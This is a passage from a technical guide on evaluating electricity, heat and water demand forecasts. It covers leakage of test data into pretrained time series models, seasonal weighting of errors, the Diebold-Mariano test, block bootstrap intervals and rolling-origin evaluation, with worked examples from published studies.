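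A model can also learn about the test period from other series. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment with public transport in Madrid, in which the model never trained on the metro's passenger numbers. Its MAE on the metro was 439 when its training data for buses, roads and trains stopped before the metro's test period, and 43% lower, at 248, when they extended through it. Load data can leak information in the same way, because neighbouring towns share heatwaves and holidays. The Madrid series were unusually alike, though, so 43% is probably close to the worst case. In Meyer and colleagues' own experiment, adding the 2020 data of seven stock indices to a training set of 484 series reduced the error on an eighth index during the crash by about 12%.

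The best measurement for a released model suggests that pretraining contamination has a small effect. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared Chronos's performance on US rain gauges in its training files with its performance on nearby gauges that weren't. The gauges in the training files were slightly harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, the researchers put any advantage from training on a gauge below about 5 to 6% of the model's training loss, although their design could reliably detect only a gap of 11.5% or more.

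They also explain why the effect is small. They planted copies of series in the training data and continued training several models. Most models forecast a series noticeably better only after training on an exact copy between 8 and 80 times. They estimate that Chronos's original training included each day of the rain records only about once. But the result may not carry over to electricity, because TimesFM also benefited from near-copies and load repeats itself far more than rain does. The researchers couldn't run the same test on the Portuguese load data, because they couldn't reproduce the version in the training files from the raw archive.

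Model developers and benchmark designers have responded in several ways:

- The developers of two 2025 models, TiRex and Toto, left a widely copied solar dataset out as a precaution, as Meyer and colleagues report.
- *fev-bench* (2025), a set of forecasting tasks, relies on developers to declare any overlap and then removes the effect of those tasks from the overall score.
- *It's TIME* (2026) uses fresh datasets, but nothing prevents later models from training on them.
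- *TSFMAudit* (2026) retrains a model briefly on a dataset and looks for signs of familiarity, such as how far the model's parameters move. Yang and colleagues tried that one signal on the rain gauges and found no difference, though the full method combines several signals.

Meyer and colleagues propose a stricter rule, that all test data must be later than the training data of every model in the comparison. This prevents overlap by date and is the simplest solution for a utility. If the latest training data for any of the models are from the end of 2025, the test can use January to June 2026. A Brønderslev test on 2019 data would break this rule for every current model.

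*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) points out that a pretrained model can still be familiar with the kind of series in a later test set. This matters for a claim that the model works on any new type of data, but less for a utility, because the model will be just as familiar with the kind of series it forecasts in operation.

### Repeated use of the test block

Each time developers see the test score, they can change the model, and they keep the changes that improve the score. In the earlier example, the best of 20 equally good versions looked about 0.6 points better than it was. The best of 5 would look about 0.35 points better and the best of 100 about 0.75, so the bias grows more and more slowly as versions are added. In practice, the bias is smaller because all the versions are tested on the same weeks, so their scores move together.

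Later information can enter a model through the choice of inputs, as appears to have happened in the heat study. Ramachandran and colleagues compared more than 30 sets of inputs for each district. The lowest MAE in each district (99.76, 164.81 and 152.60 kWh) is also the model's final test result, so they seem to have chosen the inputs using the test year. With the trend and seasonal inputs included, the worst of 14 temperature sets had an MAE 12 to 14% higher than the best, and some of that difference must be chance. The bias is too small to overturn the model's lead of 36 to 43% over the best competing model, but its error in a new year would probably be somewhat higher than reported.

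The strictest way to keep later information out of the model is to write down every choice in advance and use the test data only once. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this for five regions of Australia's electricity market. They tested whether using a language model to read the market operator's notices improves forecasts of price spikes. They counted a spike as starting when the price rose above 600 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour after at least 15 minutes at or below that level.

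The researchers developed the models on data from July 2022 to July 2024 and froze a first version of the plan on 13 October 2026. They finalized it on 18 October after 44 amendments, many prompted by development results. The holdout covered 15 August to 17 October. On 20 October, a script opened it and produced all the forecasts before reading any outcome. The researchers had also decided to treat each notice as known 25 minutes after its creation, based on the delays they observed for 43 notices. A utility whose meter readings arrive late needs a similar rule.

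The holdout was clean, but only five spikes began in its 64 days, and they fell on three days. A spike began within the next 24 hours for 1.56% of the forecasts, compared with 14.0% in the development data. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a spike, 0 for none). On the development data, the notices improved the 24-hour Brier score by 1.65%, with a 95% interval from 0.54% to 2.74%. On the holdout, the improvement was 0.37%, with an interval from -9.74% to 1.39%, so the test could neither confirm the effect nor rule it out.

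The freeze also has weaknesses, which the researchers disclose. They kept the plan on their own computers rather than in a public registry, so outsiders can't confirm its date. All five spikes had already occurred when they froze the first version, and they added the 24-hour hypothesis after seeing a favourable result in development.

Lin and colleagues recommend choosing a holdout's length by the number of events expected in it rather than by the calendar. For a load forecast, a half-year is long enough to compare average errors but may include too few days of extreme weather to judge peak forecasts. A developer who cares mainly about peak days should count such days in earlier half-years before deciding when to run the test.

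Once someone has inspected the held-out half-year, it becomes part of the development data. ChandraMohan had already inspected the last quarter of his test data in a pilot, so he calls his results exploratory and doesn't count that quarter as independent confirmation. A utility's next untouched test data will be the months its meters haven't recorded yet.

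## Scoring by season and judging the uncertainty

Developers who test a model on a held-out half-year usually publish one number, the average error over its 182 days. That average depends on how many days fall in each season. It also depends on chance, because another half-year with the same mix of seasons would have different weather and different errors.

### Weighting the seasons

Let $e_s$ be a model's mean absolute error on the test days of season $s$, and let $D_s$ be the number of days of that season in the period of interest. The mean weighted by days is

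$$\text{MAE}_D=\frac{\sum_s D_s\,e_s}{\sum_s D_s}$$

The formula gives the test block's ordinary MAE if $D_s$ counts the days in the block, and the MAE over a year if $D_s$ counts the days in a calendar year.

Take two invented models of water demand, with errors in litres per second, and the block from 3 July to 31 December 2019:

| | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Spring | Average over the block | Average over a year |
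|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days in the block | 60 | 91 | 31 | 0 | | |
| Days in a year | 92 | 91 | 90 | 92 | | |
| Error of model A | 6 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 9.36 | 9.98 |
| Error of model B | 9 | 10 | 11 | 9 | 9.84 | 9.74 |

On the block, model A's error is (60 × 6 + 91 × 10 + 31 × 14) / 182 = 9.36, about 0.5 lower than model B's. Over a full year, B's error is about 0.2 lower than A's. The ranking changes because A forecasts well in summer and poorly in winter, and the block contains two-thirds of the summer but only a third of the winter.

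In practice the developer couldn't calculate the last column, because the block has no spring data. Weighting the other three seasons by their length gives an error of 9.97 for A and 9.99 for B, nearly a tie. Model B would have the lower error over the year if it beat A in spring by more than about 0.07, but the developer can't tell from this test whether it does.

Reweighting also makes the result depend more on a few days. The 31 days of December stand in for 90 days of winter, so each counts almost three times, and January may be colder than December. It is therefore best to publish each season's error and number of days, so that readers can apply their own weights. A heating company might count winter double because its fuel costs most then, but it should choose its weights before seeing any scores.

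The yearly nMAE, in percent, is $100\sum_s D_s e_s/\sum_s D_s\bar{y}_s$, where $D_s$ is the number of days in season $s$, $e_s$ is the mean absolute error and $\bar{y}_s$ is the mean load. Averaging the seasonal percentages weighted by days would give far too much weight to a heat network's summer, when the load is low.

If one model is ahead in every part of the year, it stays ahead however the parts are weighted. *Distributional Holt-Winters* (2026), which introduces a method for forecasting whole probability distributions, reports that its method had a lower average loss than each of the distributional benchmarks in every calendar month of the hourly test periods.

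Scores for holidays can be as informative as scores for seasons. *Forecasting time series with constraints* (2025) tests models of French national load from 1 September 2022 to 28 February 2023, and gives every score with and without holidays and the days next to them. With these days included, the classical method SARIMA had a MAPE of 3.1% and a GAM, which adds up one smooth curve per input, had 3.5%. Without them, both had 2.6%, so the GAM's larger error came from those days.

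*A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) plots forecast errors over the whole test period. On 200 low-voltage feeders in south-west Germany, errors were higher in winter and spiked in April and around Christmas. For the region's whole grid, Chronos-2, the newer of the two Chronos models, had large errors around holidays. A test from July to December would have included the errors on 3 October, a German public holiday, and at Christmas, but missed those around New Year's Day, Easter and 1 May.

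### The Battle of Water Demand Forecasting

The Italian water competition, whose results Alvisi and colleagues published in July 2025, scored every entry in four different parts of the year. The organisers had hourly inflows for ten districts from 1 January 2021 to 31 March 2023, with about 5% of the values missing. The districts ranged from a hospital area with about 200 users to a residential one with 3,200. The 31 teams forecast one week at a time:

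| Test week | Demand data available up to |
|---|---|
| 25 to 31 July 2022 | 24 July 2022 |
| 31 October to 6 November 2022 | 30 October 2022 |
| 16 to 22 January 2023 | 15 January 2023 |
| 6 to 12 March 2023 | 5 March 2023 |

The teams received the next stretch of data only after the deadline for the previous forecast, and these releases left out the demand in the earlier test weeks. For each test week they also received the weather measured at a local station, as if it were a perfect forecast. According to KWR's *Lessons learned from the Battle of Water Demand Forecasting*, written by a member of the second-placed team, teams could retrain their models on the new data but not change their structure. This mattered because the data covered both the pandemic and the time after it, when habits had changed.

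Each forecast received three scores: the MAE of the first 24 hours, the MAE of the other six days, and the largest single error in the first 24 hours. For every district, week and score, the organisers ranked the teams from 1 to 31. A team's final result was the average of its 120 ranks:

$$R=\frac{1}{120}\sum_{d=1}^{10}\sum_{w=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{3} r_{dwj}$$

Here $r_{dwj}$ is a team's rank in district $d$ and week $w$ on score $j$. The winner had an average rank of 6.6 and the last team 26.7.

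Ranks let the organisers combine districts of very different sizes, and each season's week counts equally. But ranks don't reflect the size of the margin, so a narrow loss in a close field can lower a forecast's rank as much as a serious failure. Two of the three scores also cover only the first day of each test week. All four weeks began on a Monday, so two-thirds of the final result depended on four Mondays.

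The teams had the measured rainfall, so errors in the weather forecast can't explain the poor July forecasts for rainy days in the two countryside districts with large gardens. Alvisi and colleagues conclude that most models hadn't captured the relation between demand and weather. The data before the July week included only one complete summer, and so probably few rainy summer days. Rain had less effect in these districts in the other three weeks, so a test without a summer week would hardly have revealed the fault.

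The choice of week or district also changed the order of the teams. On the July week alone, the team that finished 29th overall would have been in the middle of the table. On the city-centre district alone, the seventh-placed team would have won. The overall winner came close to last in at least one of its 120 rankings. The 29th team didn't necessarily have a good summer model, since that one July week may have suited it by chance.

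The organisers' benchmark, the four-week average that would have ranked 12th, always reproduces the daily and weekly pattern, whereas some entries gave nearly constant forecasts for a whole week or placed the peaks at the wrong hours. Most of the entries that beat the benchmark used a similar simple method as a component or check. The winning entry, by Kley-Holsteg and others, combined more than 50 models and adjusted their weights according to recent accuracy. The second-placed team considered adapting its combination in this way but chose a fixed method, which it considered safer. KWR reports that its results were the most consistent in the field but that it sacrificed peak performance to achieve this.

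Four weeks are still a small sample of a year. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), a review of price forecasting, criticises the common practice of testing on four weeks, one per season. Researchers can pick weeks that favour their method, a week rarely represents its whole season, and rare events are usually missing. The review recommends at least a year of test data. The Italian organisers prevented anyone from picking favourable weeks by setting the same weeks for everyone and keeping the demand hidden, but a dry July week might have produced a different ranking.

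### How many independent observations 26 weeks contain

A 26-week test has 4,368 hourly errors, or 182 daily ones if the model makes one forecast a day. Errors on neighbouring days tend to be alike, because a cold spell or a school holiday lasts for several days. The average is therefore less certain than it would be with 182 independent days. For $n$ daily errors whose correlation at a distance of $k$ days is $\rho_k$, the equivalent number of independent days is

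$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k}$$

If the correlation shrinks by the same factor $\rho$ with each further day, this is roughly $n(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$:

| Correlation between neighbouring days | Independent days in a 182-day test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 182 |
| 0.3 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 61 |
| 0.7 | 32 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

To compare two models, the developer should use the day-to-day correlation of the difference between their errors. It is often lower than the correlation of each model's errors, because both models fail on the same difficult days and part of the error cancels in the difference.

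Overlapping forecasts add even less independent information. Issuing a week-ahead forecast every hour in a half-year test yields 4,200 forecasts but only 25 separate weeks. ChandraMohan similarly counts the 840 week-ahead forecasts in each of his six-week test windows as about five independent blocks.

Each season has even fewer observations. The winter score for the Brønderslev dates uses little more than four weeks, all in December. Rare events can leave very few cases to average, as in the Australian price-spike holdout, where all five spikes fell on three days. Doubling a test from 26 to 52 weeks narrows the margin of error by only about 29%, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent observations.

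### The Diebold-Mariano test

Economists developed a standard test of whether one forecast is more accurate than another or merely had luck in the test period. Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, set it out. For a load test with one forecast per day, the steps are:

1. For each test day $t$, calculate each model's loss, for example its mean absolute error over the 24 hours, and subtract one from the other. The result is the loss difference $d_t$.
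2. Take the average $\bar{d}$ of all $n$ differences.
3. Estimate how much this average could vary by chance. This requires the long-run variance, which includes the covariances $\hat\gamma_k$ between differences $k$ days apart:

$$\hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{M-k}{M}\,\hat\gamma_k$$

4. Calculate $DM=\sqrt{n}\,\bar{d}/\hat\sigma$.
5. If $DM$ is above 1.96 or below -1.96, reject at the 5% level the hypothesis that the two models are equally accurate on average.

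Suppose two models differ by 0.5 litres per second on average over 182 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 3. If the days were independent, $DM$ would be $0.5\sqrt{182}/3=2.25$, a significant difference. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring days and halves with each further day, the long-run variance is three times as large. $DM$ then falls to 1.30, which could easily arise by chance.

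A day-ahead forecast fixes all 24 hours at the same moment and from the same information. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) notes that the hourly differences may therefore break the test's assumption that their statistical behaviour stays constant over time. The first step addresses this by combining all the hours of each day into a single difference.

The choice of $M$ is harder. In theory, the errors of an ideal forecast $h$ steps ahead are correlated over at most $h-1$ steps. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a study of Canadian unemployment and inflation, therefore includes $h-1$ covariances, each with full weight. It also multiplies $DM$ by a correction for small samples,

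$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}$$

and compares the result with Student's t distribution. With 182 days, the factor is 0.997 for day-ahead forecasts and 0.964 for week-ahead forecasts made daily, so it hardly matters for a half-year. The assumption about the covariances matters much more. For day-ahead forecasts it leaves out all of them, yet a load model that misses the start of a holiday period can be wrong for a fortnight. A developer should include covariances over at least a week.

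Coroneo and Iacone simulated what happens when the correlation is strong. An influence drives their simulated series, and they varied how much it persists from one step to the next. One forecast uses this influence but has a constant bias, and the other always predicts the average. They set the bias so that both forecasts were equally accurate, so the test should have declared a difference in 5% of cases. With 100 observations and only the first few covariances, it did so in 4.7% of cases at zero persistence, 9.8% at a persistence of 0.75, and 25.9% at 0.9. Using the largest possible $M$ reduced the last figure to 13.6%, still far above 5%.

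Correlation also makes real differences harder to detect. When one forecast was better, the same test detected it in 99.5% of cases without persistence but in only 33.6% when persistence was 0.75. An advantage can therefore be harder to prove over a poor benchmark than over a good rival, because poor benchmarks tend to have long runs of similar errors. In the researchers' example of euro-area inflation over 44 quarters, a simple statistical model had a mean squared error of 0.135 one quarter ahead, against 1.418 for a constant forecast of 2%. They report that the test still did not establish an advantage. A weekly persistence forecast carries a similar risk, since it can be wrong for a whole week after a sudden change in temperature.

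Hertel and colleagues ran the test separately for each series, after averaging each origin's error over a 96-hour horizon. A Transformer trained for the task was significantly better than Chronos-2 on 46% of the 200 German feeders and significantly worse on 20%. Chance alone would produce about 5% in each direction, so each model seems to be really better on some feeders. But the feeders share the same weather, so these results are much weaker evidence than 200 independent tests would be.

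Chronos-2 had the lowest average nMAE across 287 Portuguese customers, but its advantage came from customers who were hard to forecast. It was significantly better than the Transformer on only 14% of the series and significantly worse on 39%, so a company that needs good forecasts for most of its customers might prefer the Transformer. Chronos-2's pretraining data also included the training part of these series.

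### The block bootstrap

The block bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by resampling the test days. Drawing single days at random would destroy the correlation between neighbours, so the method draws whole blocks of consecutive days. For the 182-day test, with blocks of 14 days, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the loss difference $d_t$ between the two models for each day, as in the Diebold-Mariano test.
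2. Pick a starting day at random and take that day and the next 13. In the circular version, a block that reaches the end of the test period continues from its beginning.
3. Repeat this until there are 13 blocks, or 182 days. Some days will occur several times and others not at all.
4. Calculate the average difference in this artificial test period.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the averages is the 95% interval.

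If the interval for the difference between the two models excludes zero, the lead is larger than chance within the period would explain. Both models must be scored on the same resampled days. *Forecasting time series with constraints* points out that making a separate interval for each model and checking whether they overlap misses many real differences.

Pratap (2026), in *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting*, applied the method to two versions of a model for electricity prices in India, tested on 257 days from 1 January to 14 September 2026. The MAE was 397.9 rupees per megawatt-hour for the older version and 395.5 for the newer. With 10,000 resamples and 14-day blocks, the interval for the difference ran from -7.8 to 12.6. Because this includes zero, the data don't show that the newer version, which uses almost twice as many inputs, is more accurate. Pratap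 also used blocks of 7 and 28 days as checks.

These checks matter because the interval can depend heavily on the block length, according to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018). *Training on the Future* (2026), a study of models that update themselves during a test, uses blocks of twice the seasonal period and notes that any correlation extending beyond the block length makes the interval too narrow.

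*Forecasting time series with constraints* gives a theoretical rule that sets the block length to the fourth root of the number of observations. For the 4,368 hours of a half-year, that is only 8 hours, which would split every day between blocks. For load, one week is a sensible minimum, with two and four weeks as checks. *Distributional Holt-Winters* used these three lengths on its hourly data, and its intervals stayed above zero at all of them. Four weeks is about the longest block length that works for a half-year, which contains only six and a half such blocks.

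The bootstrap and the Diebold-Mariano test both assume that the average difference between the models stays the same throughout the period. Pratap names seasonal change as a limitation of his intervals for this reason. In the invented example, model A is 3 litres per second better than B in summer and 3 worse in winter, so the difference is not constant. Some resamples contain many summer blocks, and about 3% contain no December day. The interval then reflects both ordinary noise and random changes in the seasonal mix, although the number of days in each season is actually fixed.

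A developer can draw the blocks separately within each season, so that every resample keeps the seasons at 60, 91 and 31 days. December contains only about two fortnights, so its interval is very rough. Even a significant lead for A over the whole half-year would not justify preferring A for the full year, because the data don't include spring.

### The choice of reference in the Chronos study

ChandraMohan combined several test periods per year with the block bootstrap to measure how much the choice of reference forecast affects a model's apparent gain. He used eight hourly load series from Morocco, Portugal, Australia and France, with four windows a year. Each window has 42 days of validation data, a 168-hour embargo and 42 test days, which are the last 42 of a calendar quarter. The four test periods total 168 days, slightly less than a half-year, but they come from all four quarters. They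 begin on 18 February, 20 May, 20 August and 20 November, so they leave out January and July.

Neither Chronos model received weather data. One series had too many gaps in the first two quarters, which left 30 combinations of series and window at each horizon. He compared the models with four simple references:

- daily persistence, which repeats the last 24 hours;
- weekly persistence;
- a hybrid that uses the previous week for Saturday, Sunday and Monday and the previous day otherwise;
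- a blend of daily and weekly persistence,

$$\hat{y}^{\text{blend}}=\alpha\,\hat{y}^{\text{daily}}+(1-\alpha)\,\hat{y}^{\text{weekly}}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

For each case he chose the reference and the value of $\alpha$ with the lowest MAE on the validation data and kept both fixed for the test. He drew 5,000 resamples with one-week blocks and again with two-week blocks. He counted a win as clear only if both intervals favoured the same forecast. The gain is the percentage by which the model's MAE is below the reference's.

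| Horizon | Model | Median gain over weekly persistence | Median gain over the chosen reference | Clear wins over weekly persistence | Clear wins over the chosen reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Chronos-Bolt | 36.1% | 18.4% | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| 24 hours | Chronos-2 | 39.0% | 23.4% | 23 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| 168 hours | Chronos-Bolt | 17.3% | 11.9% | 21 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| 168 hours | Chronos-2 | 18.7% | 15.3% | 18 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

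Both comparisons use the same forecasts and differ only in the reference. A day ahead, the better reference halves Chronos-Bolt's median gain but hardly changes its number of clear wins, because the remaining gains are large relative to the noise. A week ahead, the gains are smaller to begin with, and eight of Chronos-Bolt's clear wins become unclear, while one unclear case becomes a clear win.

A reference chosen on 42 days isn't always the harder one to beat. For week-ahead forecasts, it did worse than weekly persistence in five of the 30 cases. In one zone of Tetouan in the last quarter, its MAE was 865.8, against 814.0 for weekly persistence. A developer can avoid relying on this choice by reporting the gain over both references for each season. ChandraMohan's summary pools the four windows, so it doesn't show whether the gain differs between winter and summer.

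Chronos-2 had a lower week-ahead error than the other Chronos model in 24 of the 30 cases, but the bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero in only 12. The intervals have no correction for the number of comparisons, and if the models did not differ, one or two of the 30 would exclude zero by chance. Twelve is far more than that, but the cases are not independent, since three of the series are zones of one city and three are Portuguese meters.

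### Differences between years

The Diebold-Mariano test and the block bootstrap measure the noise within a test block. The same half-year in another year may also be easier or harder to forecast as a whole. Write the score for the half-year of year $j$ as

$$S_j=\mu+a_j+\varepsilon_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the long-run average score, $a_j$ is the effect of that year's conditions, such as a wet summer or high energy prices, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the noise from the particular days. If $a_j$ and $\varepsilon_j$ are independent, the variance of the score is $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The block bootstrap estimates only $\sigma_\varepsilon$. One test block contains a single value of $a_j$, so no statistical method can estimate $\sigma_a$ from it, however many hours it contains.

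*Forecasting time series with constraints* reports a MAPE of 1.5% for its best model on the French test, with a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.1 points. The test covered the winter of the energy crisis, when French demand fell 10% below its historical trend. The standard deviation shows how precisely the test measured the model's error that winter, but not how much the error would change in an ordinary winter.

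Several test years are needed to estimate the other part of the uncertainty, which comes from differences between years. In the New England study by Azzone and Baviera, the MAPEs of the five test years had a standard deviation of 0.33 points, about a sixth of the average error. Noise within each year explains some of that spread, and the task was different from the French one, but differences between years may well be larger than the bootstrap margin.

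Conditions can also change within a year. In Pratap's study, the newer model averaged an MAE of 395.5 from January to mid-September, but a corrected variant of it had an MAE of 1,019 on 25 to 28 October. The interval for the earlier period, from -7.8 to 12.6, did not indicate such a change. Four days is a very small sample, though. Of two further variants, one was best on those days (789 against 828), but the other was best over the 21 days he compared up to 16 November.

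A bootstrap can cover differences between years if it draws whole years as blocks. For example, *LatENSO v1.0* (2026) evaluates a forecasting model for the tropical Pacific temperature cycle that includes El Niño. It draws 36 starting years with replacement, keeps all the forecasts from a drawn year together, and repeats the main comparisons with blocks of two, three and four years. A utility's two-year record is too short for this, because drawing two years from two gives only three different samples: the first year twice, the second year twice, or one of each.

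Weekly persistence is a partial substitute. It needs no fitting, so the developer can score it on every earlier July to December in the record, including those in the training data. If its nMAE was 10% in the test half-year but 12% and 13% in the same months of the two previous years, the test probably fell in an easy year, and the model's error is likely to be higher in a typical one. This check measures only how difficult the weeks were for persistence, and a model with weather inputs may have its largest errors in different weeks.

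## Comparing the final block with rolling-origin evaluation

In the two-year example, the forecast origin moves forward every day through the final half-year, and only the fitted model stays fixed, because its parameters date from before the cut. Descriptions of forecasting tests often contrast a "fixed" final half-year with a "rolling" evaluation, which wrongly implies that every forecast in the half-year starts from the same moment. The developer has to decide whether to refit the model during the test and, if so, how often and on how much history.

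### Fixed model, growing history and sliding window

In *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy*, a review, Tashman (2000) distinguished between updating, which gives the model new observations only as inputs, and recalibration, which re-estimates its coefficients. For single series, he recommended moving the forecast origin, recalibrating, and using more than one test period.

The half-year test in the example updates the model without recalibrating it. A developer who also recalibrates can let the history grow or keep its length constant by dropping the oldest days. The table compares the three variants for the two-year record, with recalibration every 28 days in the two that use it. The dates in the table include any days the developer sets aside for validation.

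| Variant | Fits | Data behind the forecast for 31 December 2019 | Days since the newest of these data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1 | 1 January 2018 to 2 July 2019 (548 days) | 182 |
| Growing history | 7 | 1 January 2018 to 17 December 2019 (716 days) | 14 |
| Sliding window of 365 days | 7 | 18 December 2018 to 17 December 2019 (365 days) | 14 |

A growing training history keeps every earlier example of a season. A sliding window drops data from customers and habits that no longer exist, but a one-year window contains each season only once. In the Delft study, for example, Vasulkar and colleagues had to switch off the yearly cycle in one of their methods because each fit used only one year of data.

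### Counting origins and fits

For a test of $T$ days, a horizon of $H$ days and a step of $s$ days between origins, the number of origins is

$$K=\left\lfloor\frac{T-H}{s}\right\rfloor+1$$

The last origin must leave room for a complete forecast, so the first and last origins can be at most $T-H$ days apart. Neupane tested models of the Erbil homes on 359 days, with a 30-day horizon and an origin every seven days. The formula gives $(359-30)/7+1=48$ origins, which matches the number he reports. A half-year test has 182 origins for day-ahead forecasts made daily, 176 for week-ahead forecasts made daily, and 26 for week-ahead forecasts made weekly.

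If the developer refits every $r$ days, the number of fits is

$$F=\left\lfloor\frac{(K-1)\,s}{r}\right\rfloor+1$$

Neupane refitted his statistical models and decision trees every 28 days, which makes 12 fits for the 48 origins. Between refits, the statistical models received new readings but kept their coefficients.

The step affects which days of the week are scored as well as the number of origins. All 48 origins in the Erbil study are Sundays, so the one-day-ahead scores cover only Mondays. This probably matters little in Erbil, where average use on a Monday is within 3% of the weekly mean. It would badly distort the score in Brønderslev's area B, whose large office restarts on Monday mornings. A step of eight days would avoid the problem, giving 42 origins in the same test period, six on each day of the week.

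Overlapping forecast windows also inflate the number of forecasts. The Erbil study has 54,720 forecasts per model (48 origins × 30 days × 38 homes), but its test period holds fewer than 12 non-overlapping 30-day windows.

### Which design best predicts later error

In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2020) compared how well different test designs estimate a model's error on later data. They used 174 real series and three artificial ones to compare variants of cross-validation, a single test at the end of the series, and tests that move forward through time. For stationary series, cross-validation with unshuffled blocks worked well. For series whose behaviour changes over time, the most accurate estimates came from a holdout repeated in several test periods, each time training on data before a chosen point and testing on data after it.

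Load is rarely stationary, so the result for changing series applies here. By that standard, a final half-year is right to train on the past and test on the future, but it provides only one repetition. *EasyResearch* also found that a single score on the final period was an unreliable estimate.

Bias in the estimates does not affect the choice between models if it is the same for all of them. Whether the evaluation design changes which model comes out best is therefore a separate question, which two studies have examined directly.

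### Two air-pollution studies in which the best model changed

Both studies forecast the daily concentration of PM10 (airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across) and not load. García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026), in *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, used one station in the Spanish city of Elche. They compared XGBoost with SARIMA and with persistence, which here repeats the last measured value, at horizons of one to seven days. Their measure is the skill of a model $m$ at horizon $h$:

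$$SS_m(h)=1-\frac{\text{Err}_m(h)}{\text{Err}_{\text{pers}}(h)}$$

Positive skill means that the model beats persistence. XGBoost trained once on 2017 to 2022 and tested on 2023 had a skill between 0.23 and 0.30 at every horizon. When it was refitted every month on a growing history and tested over 47 months from 2020 to 2023, its average skill one day ahead was -0.19, and it failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 months. It had a clear advantage only at five to seven days, with a skill of 0.07 to 0.14. SARIMA had positive skill and beat XGBoost at all seven horizons.

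The experiment changed several things at once. The two tests cover different years, and the rolling one includes the pandemic. The first monthly models had only three years of history, and the 2017 record covers only about half the days. SARIMA's parameters stayed fixed during the rolling test, so its lead over XGBoost can't have come from refitting.

Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, repeated the comparison at 425 stations in Europe and 365 in the United States. They scored both designs on the same days, with origins at the start of each month in the last two years of the record. They fitted each model once in the static design and refitted it every month in the rolling design. They counted a change of winner at a station if the best model differed between the designs at four or more of the seven horizons.

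They also measured how often the winner changes when only a minor detail of the design varies. For the rolling design they moved the refitting dates by 15 days, and for the static design they moved the end of the training data by one or three months. The table gives the share of stations where the winner changed.

| What changed | Europe, 3 models | US, 3 models | Europe, 9 models | US, 9 models |
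|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static design replaced by rolling | 35.3% | 31.5% | 60.2% | 67.4% |
| Refitting dates, rolling design | 4.9% | 6.3% | 22.8% | 27.4% |
| End of training data, static design | 0.8% | 1.2% | 27.2% | 16.2% |

With three models, the choice of evaluation design changed the winner at about a third of the stations, at least five times as often as either minor detail. With nine models, moving the refitting dates by two weeks changed the winner at more than a fifth of the stations. A developer comparing many similar models should therefore not rely on the ranking of the top few from a single run with either design.

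The static design had an obvious handicap. Monahan and da Silva trained it on only the first 75% of the history before the test, so at the median station its data ended nearly two years before the test began (637 days in Europe and 625 in the United States). They checked whether this explained the result by training the European models right up to the start of the test. For this they used a measure of how much the whole ranking moves, based on Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$:

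$$D=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{h=1}^{7}\left(1-\tau_h\right)$$

The measure is 0 for identical rankings and 2 for complete reversal. With $M$ models, each pair that swaps places at one horizon adds $4/[M(M-1)]$ to that horizon's term, or 0.67 for three models. The average was 0.801 with the gap and 0.773 without it. Either way, a little more than one of the three pairs swapped places per horizon on average, so the gap was not the main cause of the swaps.

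Most of the changes occurred where the models were nearly equal. The average displacement was 0.624 at the 83 European stations where a Diebold-Mariano test found a difference in accuracy, and 0.844 at the others. The rolling design also separated the models less clearly, leaving all three as possible best models in 65% of cases, compared with 9% under the static design.

The Elche reversal was unusual, as the lead passed from XGBoost to persistence at only 0.9% of the European stations. When Monahan and da Silva tested the Elche station with the same days in both designs, the winner did not change. They also report that the original reversal appears under a strict rule for missing data and disappears under a looser one.

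Neither study shows that the rolling design picks the better model, because neither measured how the two chosen models performed afterwards. The final block tests a model left unchanged for two years, while the rolling design tests one refitted every month, so each can pick the right model for its own case.

For load, the result probably applies most when models perform similarly. In the Erbil study, the best configuration had a week-ahead MAE of 5.52 kWh, and 14 of the 24 configurations were within 0.23 kWh of it. A different evaluation design could easily reorder them. Where one model leads by a third, as in the heat study, a change of design is much less likely to matter.

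### Refitting in load and heat studies

Hertel and colleagues forecast electricity load for the grid of the German state of Baden-Württemberg and for 200 low-voltage feeders there. They trained new models every month, using the latest month for validation and everything earlier for training. Forecasts started every hour and reached 96 hours ahead. The Transformer refitted monthly had lower errors on both data sets than one trained once a year. They attribute this to new appliances and changed habits, which the refitted model could learn. They made this comparison only for the Transformer, so it doesn't show whether refitting would have changed the ranking of the ten methods.

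Their feeder data also show how refitting allows a longer test on a short record. The record covers only two years, from April 2023 to March 2025, and the test uses the last 12 months so that it covers all four seasons. With a fixed model, such a long test would leave too little history for training. With monthly refits, only the first models have a short history. The model for April 2024 trained on 11 months, while the one for March 2025 trained on 22.

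The drawback of rolling-origin evaluation is that its score averages over models trained on very different amounts of data. In London, the networks still improved when the training data grew from nine to twelve months, so scores from the first few months of such a test are probably a little worse than the model would achieve later.

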